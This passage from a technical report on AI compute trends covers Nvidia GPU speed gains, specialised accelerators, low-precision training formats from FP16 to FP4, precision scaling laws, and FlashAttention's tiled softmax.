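Complex instructions include those of the tensor cores and some simpler predecessors. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's version works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. Die size is the area of silicon. The B200 GPU combines two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print.

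Between the H100 and the B200, Dally's factor for number formats doubled, the die area doubled and the process node contributed a factor of 1.2. The factors for complex instructions and sparsity didn't change, so by Nvidia's own account better instructions contributed nothing to the latest fivefold gain. Two dies also cost more to make than one, so doubling the area raises speed per chip by much more than speed per dollar.

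These are peak inference speeds published by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and they use different number formats. The K20X's 3.94 trillion operations a second are in FP32, while the H100's 4,000 trillion are in 8-bit formats with sparsity. Sparsity doubles the peak speed but requires matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, and training runs generally use dense matrices without it. A run that moved from FP32 on the K20X to dense 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 would have a peak speed about 250 times higher (990 ÷ 3.94), or about 500 times higher if it could use an 8-bit format throughout.

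Dally's slides also include results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of several standard models. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first submissions two and a half years earlier. Better software had meanwhile made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures come from the same model, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold increase in peak 16-bit speed.

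How much credit each cause deserves is partly a matter of judgement. Dally credits the move from 32 to 8 bits with a 16-fold gain because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' width. In his energy table, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one takes 0.2 pJ, a ratio of 15.5. Del Sozzo and colleagues note, however, that halving the width usually only doubles the speed of a finished chip, because the chip also has to move and add the numbers. By that rule, the move from 32 to 8 bits accounts for a factor of four, and the other causes together account for a factor of 250 instead of about 62.

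### Huang's law and two slower estimates

The rapid rise is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. IEEE Spectrum coined the name, according to Merritt's article *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. In a 2018 speech quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang compared a 25-fold speedup of molecular simulations over five years with a tenfold gain from Moore's law. His figure for Moore's law was high, since doubling every two years gives a 5.7-fold gain in five years.

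By 2024, Nvidia's claim had become a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. It compared the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison mixes number formats, even though narrower formats can do less, and that formats cannot keep getting narrower. The claim also rests on only five GPUs or chip generations. Dividing by four to adjust for the narrower format and by two for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% a year. That figure still includes the one-time gain from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017 and the gain from the B200's second die.

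Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT instead collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. FP16 speed without sparsity grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years. Launch prices rose 15% a year, so FP16 speed per dollar grew more slowly, at 41% a year. The price trend is less certain than the speed trend because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its top chips, and the group had to leave out about a third of the GPUs.

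Memory improved far more slowly than computing speed. Its capacity doubled every 3.3 years and its bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read it, every 3.4 years. The ratio of FP16 speed to bandwidth rose by about a third each year. Dally's *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (2021) lists 3.95 trillion FLOP/s and 250 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's 2012 generation, so a program had to do 16 operations for each byte it read to keep the chip busy. The V100 needed 139 operations per byte, and the H100 needs about 290. Tensor cores therefore made slow memory a bigger problem for software.

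Epoch AI reports much slower growth in FP16 speed, at 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Over ten years, the MIT estimate implies a 127-fold gain and Epoch AI's a 22-fold gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, Epoch AI covers about 170 devices from many companies, including some devices that are rarely used. Second, it treats tensor cores as a separate series, while the MIT group joins ordinary and tensor speeds into one trend. The group argues that the two kinds of core share the same limited chip area, so designers can trade one for the other.

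The treatment of tensor cores probably accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that switching from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores makes a chip roughly ten times as fast. The MIT group uses FP32 speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits, so this switch falls near the middle of the period its data cover. A tenfold gain spread evenly over 18 years is 14% a year, and removing it cuts annual growth from 62% to about 43%. A jump in the middle of the period steepens a fitted line more than an evenly spread gain does, and allowing for this gives about 34%, close to Epoch AI's 36%. Both results are rough because the GPUs are not spread evenly over the years.

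Epoch AI doesn't fully separate the two kinds of core, since it lists the B200 at 2.2 quadrillion FLOP/s in both its FP16 and tensor-core series. A later Epoch AI overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, puts growth in performance per chip at about 60% a year since 2015, close to the MIT figure. The 62% rate describes how much faster Nvidia's chips became, but a forecaster who extends it assumes another jump as large as the tensor core every couple of decades.

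Comparing chips from before and after the jump supports the lower rate. From the V100 in 2017 to the B300 in 2025, both of which have tensor cores, dense 16-bit speed rose 20-fold, or 44% a year. Power rose from 300 to 1,100 watts, so speed per watt grew only 23% a year. From the K20X to the V100, speed per watt had more than doubled each year, partly because the format changed from FP32 to FP16.

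### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, published two years after the first tensor cores, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) predicted that the gains from specialisation would run out. They argue that most of these gains come from arranging a computation well within a given number of transistors. When that number stops growing, designers have fewer new arrangements to try, and each further improvement is smaller.

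To test this, Fuchs and Wentzlaff separate two causes of a chip's improvement:

> total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from specialisation

Dividing a chip's total speedup by an estimate of the speedup from manufacturing technology alone leaves the part that came from better design. For example, if a new chip is 300 times as fast as an old one, and its smaller, faster and more numerous transistors account for a factor of 200, then specialisation contributed a factor of 1.5, even though the chip does only one task and its speed might seem to come mostly from specialised design.

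Chips for mining Bitcoin illustrate the limits of specialisation. To earn new coins, a miner runs candidate inputs through SHA-256, a fixed function that scrambles data into 256 bits, until a result meets a set condition. Miners have no shortcut, so they try as many inputs as they can. A chip designer can remove everything that SHA-256 doesn't need and fill the chip with copies of the remaining circuit. After that, the main way to go faster is to fit in more copies or run them at a higher clock speed, and both depend on transistors. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, the design of mining chips changed little apart from a few one-time optimisations.

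The blog calls this pattern "computational confinement", where a fixed, simple task leaves little to improve once someone has built a reasonable chip for it. It describes a second pattern in graphics processing, where chips gain by doing more work in parallel. That requires more transistors and enough power to switch them on. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the parts of a chip that have to stay off because running everything at once would produce too much heat.

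Matrix multiplication, like mining, is a fixed and simple operation, and Dally's energy table implies that designers have already removed most of the instruction overhead. But neural networks tolerate some rounding, so designers can also simplify the arithmetic by using shorter numbers or skipping some multiplications. In Dally's second breakdown, number formats and sparsity together account for a factor of 64 out of 4,800. Mining chips had no equivalent source of gains, because one wrong bit makes a mining result useless.

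The increase in GPU speed since 2019 is consistent with the prediction, because much of it came from silicon and power. Dally attributes a threefold gain to all the process improvements from 28 to 4 nanometres, so they explain at most a factor of three in the 20-fold rise from the V100 to the B300. The B300's second die explains another factor of two. The remaining factor of at least 3.3 has to come from higher power and from giving more of each die to the tensor cores.

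Some of that area came from circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and neural networks don't. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that one A100 chip design has 32 64-bit cores in each processing block, while the B300 has fewer than eight. In 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia is still gaining from further specialisation, but it can't repeat the gain from removing the 64-bit circuits.

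### Designs with room left

The ceiling of 1.27 applies only to gains from reducing instruction overhead. Merritt reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue, and in his 2024 talk Dally estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together make hardware about ten times more efficient without any further cut in instruction overhead. As a demonstration, he described an Nvidia test chip that does 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for an H100 in 8-bit formats. But the test chip only runs inference, and it reached that figure with 4-bit inputs, half of them zero, at the lowest voltage in its operating range, where chips run slowly.

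Data movement is a promising target because fetching numbers takes a lot of energy. In Dally's figures, reading 32 bits takes 5 pJ from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, 50 pJ from a larger memory on the same chip and 640 pJ from a separate memory chip. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 pJ. Fetching one 16-bit weight from a separate memory chip therefore uses about 320 pJ, as much energy as 290 multiplications.

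Training spreads the energy of fetching a weight over many tokens. If the chip uses each weight for 256 tokens before fetching the next, the fetch adds 1.25 pJ to each multiplication, about as much as the multiplication itself. When a chip generates text for a single user, the fetch adds the full 320 pJ. Designs that mainly avoid memory traffic should therefore improve inference much more than training.

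The US company Cerebras makes a single "wafer-scale" processor from nearly a whole silicon wafer. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of separate chips, which then exchange data over slower external links. The third generation of the Cerebras processor has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its cores. For models too large to fit in this memory, a separate unit stores the weights and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. Cerebras has trained language models this way, including a family with up to 13 billion parameters that it released in 2023. However, a wafer-scale processor costs much more than a single conventional chip, so its higher speed doesn't necessarily mean more training per dollar.

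Other designs keep a model's weights in on-chip memory spread over many ordinary-sized chips. The first chip from Groq, another US company, has 230 megabytes of such memory and no separate memory chips. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 300 of them. The design makes inference fast, and Groq sells its chips for that use. Training also has to store intermediate results, as well as corrections and running averages for every parameter, and these can take many times as much space as the weights.

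Hard-wired designs are the most specialised. The start-up Etched designed its Sohu chip to run only transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and offers it for inference. A transformer-only chip could in principle support training if it also had circuits for the backward pass and enough memory. Taalas, another start-up, builds the weights of one finished model into the chip, so the chip hardly needs to fetch them. Such a chip cannot train the model it contains, because training changes the weights at every step.

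Of these designs, only Cerebras's wafer-scale processor has been used to train large language models, and its effect on training cost is hard to judge from outside the company. Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar covers neither Cerebras nor Groq.

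## Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 4

Smaller number formats account for a 16- to 32-fold gain in Dally's breakdowns, more than any other cause, and for a factor of two in Google's "nearly 3x" claim for the TPU 8t. But circuits for smaller formats speed up training only if the model learns despite the extra rounding. Developers needed new methods to make that possible at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

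### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, the exponent bits store a power of two, and the mantissa bits store the digits after a leading 1. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2². More exponent bits let a format hold a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits put neighbouring values closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
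|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Apart from the sign, FP4 can hold only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Halving a format's bit width usually at least doubles peak speed, because multiplier area shrinks roughly with the square of the width and the area of the surrounding circuits shrinks in proportion to the width. Halving the width also halves memory traffic, which speeds up kernels limited by memory bandwidth.

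The exact speed ratio depends on how designers divide up the chip. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), FP8 runs twice as fast as BF16 on both the GB200 and the later GB300, while FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. A 6-bit format is no faster than FP8 on either chip. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, FP16 on matrix circuits was on average about 8 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, 8-bit integers were 13 times as fast, and 4-bit integers were 18 times as fast. Part of that gain comes from the matrix circuits, which older FP32 hardware lacks.

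### FP16 and BF16

A gradient is the correction that the backward pass computes for a parameter. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and the parameter doesn't change.

*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) prevented this with loss scaling. Before the backward pass, the software multiplies the loss, which measures the model's error, by a constant, so every gradient grows by the same factor. With a factor of 8, the gradient in the example becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which FP16 rounds to 2 × 2⁻²⁴. Dividing by 8 in FP32 then gives 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, within 1% of the original gradient. An object detector that failed to train in FP16 without scaling reached 77.1% average precision with a factor of 8, compared with 76.9% in FP32.

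A gradient that doesn't round to zero can still be lost when the software adds it to a parameter. If a parameter is 1 and the update is 0.0001, FP16 rounds the sum back to 1, because the next larger value it can hold is 1.00098. A thousand such updates should raise the parameter to 1.1 but would leave it at 1. Narang and colleagues therefore kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, added the updates to that copy, and rounded it to FP16 for each pass. When they updated FP16 weights directly, a Mandarin speech recogniser lost 80% of its accuracy.

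They also found that some networks needed FP32 to add up the products in a matrix multiplication. With these safeguards, FP16 matched FP32 on image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, in models with up to 215 million parameters. On Nvidia's Volta GPUs, individual operations ran 2 to 6 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32 when memory or arithmetic was the bottleneck. The peak speed of the V100, a Volta chip, is eight times as high in FP16 as in FP32. They left the speed of whole training runs to future work.

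BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32 and can hold the gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ directly. However, it rounds more coarsely than FP16. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives its relative precision as about 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for FP16. Small updates vanish even more easily at that precision, so BF16 training usually keeps the FP32 master weights, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). BF16 is as wide as FP16 and brings no extra peak speed.

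### FP8 and fine-grained scaling

FP8 covers such a small range that one scaling factor for a whole matrix is often not enough. Suppose most values in a matrix are near 0.001 and one is 1,000. To bring the large value down to 448, the maximum in this FP8 variant, the software has to divide everything by about 2.2. The small values become about 0.00045 and round to zero, because the variant's smallest positive number is 0.00195.

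The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this in DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. A block is a 128 × 128 square of weights or a strip of 128 activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. An outlier can then affect only the numbers in its own block.

Adding up the products caused a separate problem. Hopper chips, the H100's generation, keep only 13 or 14 bits after the binary point when they sum FP8 products, so small terms disappear from long sums. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's software moves the running total to FP32 after every 128 elements. In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the chip does work that software had to do before, as happened with BF16. Its tensor cores apply the block scales, and measurements of its ordinary FP8 instructions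 found 25 bits after the binary point.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, trained for about a trillion tokens each, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. DeepSeek stated that FP8 theoretically doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications that use it.

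### FP4 and its extra methods

FP4 has only eight magnitudes, so training in it needs even smaller blocks. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, with one more FP32 scale for the whole matrix. If the largest number in a block is 12, dividing by a scale of 2 reduces it to 6, the largest FP4 value. A 3 in the same block becomes 1.5, which FP4 can represent exactly. A 0.8 becomes 0.4 and rounds to 0.5, which gives 1 when multiplied by the scale again, while a 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

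Small gradients would therefore vanish again. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing between the two nearest values at random, with the closer one more likely. In the example, 0.2 becomes 0.5 40% of the time and 0 the other 60%, so the average is still 0.2. Each result is less accurate than with ordinary rounding, but the errors tend to cancel over many gradients. Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, because the added noise does more harm than good in the forward pass.

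*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds three more methods:

- A Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts groups of 16 numbers in different combinations, spreads outliers over the group. It turns a single 16 among fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers of size 4. Applying it to both matrices leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding. Nvidia uses it only when computing the gradients of the weights.
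- Weights share a scale in 16 × 16 squares rather than in rows. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, and with row-wise scales it would work with differently rounded weights from those in the forward pass.
- About 15% of the layers that multiply by weight matrices, mostly near the end of the network, stay in a wider format. Training diverged when Nvidia used FP4 in all of them.

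Nvidia used this combination to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The average coding score was lower in FP4, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, which Nvidia suspects may be noise. Switching to BF16 late in training reduced the gap in loss. Nvidia did not set out to measure speed.

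Nvidia used almost the same method at frontier scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Because a second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss between the BF16 copies and the NVFP4 run was below 0.4%, less than for Nvidia's earlier, smaller models.

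This is weaker evidence than a full comparison, because a copy that has already trained for trillions of tokens in FP4 may not recover everything it lost. The copy from 16 trillion tokens ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but training had become unstable by then and the loss diverged in both formats. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so FP4 rounding after that point probably did not sustain it.

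### Measured speed and the price of a higher loss

FP4's peak speed is four to six times that of BF16, but whole training runs gain much less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a gain of about 20% for a run that processed 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Quartet II* (2026) measured speed-ups of 1.48 to 1.68 times on Nvidia's B200 for models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters, with larger models gaining more. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a model with 405 billion parameters trained 1.9 times as fast as in FP8. But it describes only its inference comparison as using the same hardware, so a newer chip may have contributed to the training speed-up.

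Much of the shortfall comes from work that FP4 does not speed up. Software has to find the scales, round the numbers and store them in the order the tensor cores need. Attention, in which a language model relates tokens to one another, stays in wider formats, as do several other operations.

In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) merged the rounding and packing steps into the kernels around them. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 160 billion tokens and compared his kernels with Nvidia's library on the same type of chip. MXFP4, the format in the last row of the table, is an industry-standard 4-bit format with 32 numbers per block and scales restricted to powers of two.

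| Training method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed-up | Final loss above BF16 | Speed-up after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's library | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.97 |
| The same, with the last four blocks of layers in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.10 |
| MXFP4, Hu's kernels | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.03 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the speed-up that remains if the FP4 model trains for longer to match the BF16 loss. It is based on another Nvidia experiment, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above with MXFP4, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to close that gap of about one point. If every percentage point requires 36% more tokens, closing a gap of 1.34% requires 51% more (1.36 to the power of 1.34), which cancels the 1.47-fold speed-up.

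By this estimate, FP4 brought an 8-billion-parameter model almost no gain in effective compute. The estimate probably understates the gain in Hu's run, since his models trained on fewer tokens and loss falls faster early in training. The result also depends on how performance is measured. Hu found that the methods ranked differently on benchmarks than on training loss, and Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its benchmark scores despite the higher loss.

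The result looks better at frontier scale. At the same ratio of extra tokens to loss gap, closing Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss gap of less than 0.4% would take at most 13% more tokens, so most of a speed-up of 1.5 times or more would remain. The true increase is probably larger, because loss falls very slowly after 20 trillion tokens.

### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a formula. They trained 465 language models in different formats and found that rounding acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

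> loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E
>
> N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the data. The factor in brackets is the share of the parameters that still counts after rounding. It appears three times because low-precision training rounds the weights, the activations and the numbers used in attention.

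Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P (parameters × training tokens × bits), so halving the bits allows twice as many parameters for the same data and compute. They find a best width of 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to keep the same loss. The table shows the trade-off for γ = 4, an illustrative value that roughly reproduces both results.

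| Bits | Share of parameters that counts | Parameters for the same cost | Effective size compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 2× | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 4× | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 8× | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1% | 16× | 0.18 |

For the same cost, a model at 8 bits is effectively 37% larger than one at 16 bits. Going down to 4 bits loses most of that gain, and at 2 bits the model is effectively half as large as at 16.

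If a developer fixes the size of the model and trains it on more data, as is common for small models meant to be cheap to run, the law predicts that the best width increases.

These results come from small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The law is based on integer formats with rounding only in the forward pass, although the best width was also near 7 to 8 bits in larger tests with floating-point numbers. It also assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, which the FP4 measurements contradict. A smaller speed-up would make narrow formats less attractive than they appear in the table.

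Better training methods have the opposite effect. *QuEST* (2025) presents a rounding method for which 4 bits is the best width, slightly ahead of 3 bits and clearly ahead of wider formats. γ therefore depends on the software. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar and colleagues' law predicts losses poorly at low precision, and proposes another that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately.

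That law also predicts that, beyond a certain amount of data, further training makes a low-precision model worse. Larger models and smaller blocks raise this limit. Nemotron 3 Ultra showed no sign of reaching it. Over the first 5 billion tokens of each comparison, its gap to BF16 was 0.27% after 5 trillion tokens of training, 0.28% after 10 trillion and 0.25% after 16 trillion. No established theory predicts where the limit should lie, because knowledge of low-precision scaling is still "predominantly empirical", according to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026).

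### Two halvings left

Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more before reaching 1 bit. If each halving doubles peak speed, smaller formats have increased it eightfold and can increase it at most another fourfold. Nvidia went from 16-bit tensor cores in the V100 (2017) to 4-bit ones in the B200 (2024). Two doublings in seven years add about 22% a year to peak speed. At the same pace, 1-bit training chips would arrive around 2031 and this source of growth would end.

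The last two halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would probably bring less than a factor of four. With one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, and a 1-bit format with the same scales would use 1.5, so memory traffic would fall by a factor of three. Multiplying 1-bit numbers needs almost no circuitry, but the chip would still have to add up the products in a wider format.

Operations outside the matrix multiplications limit the gain further. In a test on a single RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, *Quartet II* found that a small model in NVFP4 spent about 60% of its training time on operations that FP4 does not affect. If a 2-bit format halved the remaining 40%, the run would be 1.25 times as fast. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make it only 1.67 times as fast. Larger models spend a smaller share of their time on these operations and could gain more.

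*QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but with a worse trade-off between loss and resource use than at 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models in which only the weights are shortened, and also treats fewer bits as a loss of effective parameters. Such models need less memory at inference, but Kumar and colleagues point out that they save no computation in training, because the matrix multiplications still run in the wider format.

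Developers can still get more speed from existing formats. Hu's fastest kernels ran at about twice the speed of BF16 on a chip generation whose peak FP4 speed is at least four times its BF16 peak. Closing this gap would raise utilisation.

### Joint credit

A narrower number format speeds up training only if the chip has circuits for it and the training method tolerates the rounding. Suppose that switching from 16 bits to FP8 doubles training speed. Neither the FP8 circuits nor the FP8 software gives any speedup alone, so whichever arrives second appears to cause the entire doubling. An analyst who credits each with a factor of two would overstate the combined gain as fourfold. Splitting the credit evenly, which is only a convention, gives each a factor of 1.41 (the square root of two).

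Some of the 2017 experiments tested the software without the new hardware. Narang and colleagues trained their speech models on older Maxwell GPUs, which lack tensor cores, and stored numbers in FP16 to imitate the new chips. This showed that the models would reach full accuracy, but it could not measure the speed of the tensor cores. Hu compared different software on one type of chip and found that his kernels were 35% faster than Nvidia's library, although both used 4-bit numbers.

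Pilz and colleagues' convention counts the whole gain as peak operations per dollar, so any shortfall has to be counted under the other factors. Hu's BF16 run used about 44% of the chip's BF16 peak. If the FP4 peak is four times as high, his MXFP4 run used about 22% of it. Peak speed then quadruples, utilisation halves, and the higher loss counts as lower algorithmic efficiency. Later kernel improvements would raise utilisation and so count as a software gain, even though the new circuits made them possible.

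This convention makes software's contribution easy to overlook once a method becomes standard. Loss scaling was a research result in 2017. Common training frameworks now adjust the scaling factor automatically, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that developers can usually switch this on with one setting or a few lines of code.

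## FlashAttention and faster software on the same chip

Developers can also speed up training on the chips they already have by rewriting the software, without lowering numerical precision. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that once transistors stop shrinking, faster computing will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. They expected these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

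### One matrix multiplication, nine programs

*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, by Leiserson's co-author Schardl (2023), illustrates such gains with a program that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Every version of the program performs the same 137 billion operations. The table shows the timings from FastCode's *mxm demo*, a set of course slides on the same example.

| Version | Running time, seconds | Speed-up over the previous version | Speed-up over Python | Share of the processor's peak |
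|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Loops running in parallel | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
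| Vector instructions chosen by the programmer | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

According to course slides from UC Riverside, Python is slow because an interpreter works through the program as it runs, whereas a compiler turns C into machine code beforehand. Reordering the loops lets the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Dividing the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in small, fast memories near the arithmetic units, and vector instructions process several numbers at once.

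The final program takes less than half a second instead of almost six hours. But it already runs at 41.7% of the processor's peak speed, so further rewriting could make it at most 2.4 times as fast.

The gain also depends on the starting point. A programmer who began with optimised C would get a 140-fold speedup, while one who already used Intel's professionally tuned library, which takes 0.41 seconds, would gain only 5%. Neural network software has long relied on such libraries for matrix multiplication, so AI developers could never have gained a 53,000-fold speedup from it. They had more to gain in operations that lacked a well-tuned kernel, such as attention.

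### The roofline model

The roofline model gives an upper limit on a kernel's speed:

> speed limit = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the speed limit rises in a straight line to the break-even point, then stays flat. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). At its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, it therefore breaks even at 295 operations per byte.

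A dot product does half an operation per byte, which limits it to less than 0.2% of the H100's peak. A kernel that does 100 operations per byte is limited to about a third of the peak. Above 295 operations per byte, arithmetic speed sets the limit, and reducing memory traffic further no longer helps.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so newer chips have higher break-even points. The A100, the H100's predecessor, peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s and reads up to 2 trillion bytes a second, so it breaks even at 156 operations per byte. A kernel that does 200 operations per byte could in principle reach the A100's full peak, but only 68% of the H100's. It would still run faster on the H100, but with lower utilisation.

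### How FlashAttention works

Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query by the key of every token it can use, which gives one score per pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Models run many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

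The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text length. For 8,192 tokens, each head has 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. The head's queries take up only 2 megabytes if each query has 128 numbers. Standard software writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values.

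This slows even the matrix multiplications in attention. Computing each score takes 256 operations (128 multiplications and 128 additions), and the result takes up two bytes, so the chip does 128 operations per byte written. On an H100, that limits the computation of scores to 43% of peak speed. The softmax does far fewer operations per byte.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the memory traffic by never storing the full set of attention scores. Its kernel divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. It computes the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys at a time, uses them immediately and then discards them.

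Softmax stands in the way of this, because each weight depends on the sum over all scores. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running softmax. For each query, it stores the largest score so far (m), a running sum (ℓ) and a running output (O). In the form used since version 2, each new block of scores s and values v changes them as follows:

> m_new = the larger of m and the largest s in the block
>
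> ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m_new)
>
> O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

After the last block, dividing O by ℓ gives the exact result. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store.

Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first block, with values of 10 and 20, and scores of 5 and 4 in the second, with values of 30 and 40. This example uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the numbers simple. After the first block, the running maximum m is 3, the sum of the weights ℓ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the weighted sum of the values O is 2.5 + 20 = 22.5. The second block raises m to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and O by a quarter. It then adds 1 + 0.5 to ℓ and 30 + 20 to O, which gives 1.8125 and 55.625. Dividing O by ℓ gives 30.7, the same result as a softmax over all four scores at once.

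During training, the backward pass needs the attention weights again. Standard software keeps them in memory, while FlashAttention keeps only m and ℓ for each query and recomputes the weights block by block. This increases the number of matrix multiplications in the backward pass from four to five, but the memory that attention needs grows in proportion to the text length instead of its square.

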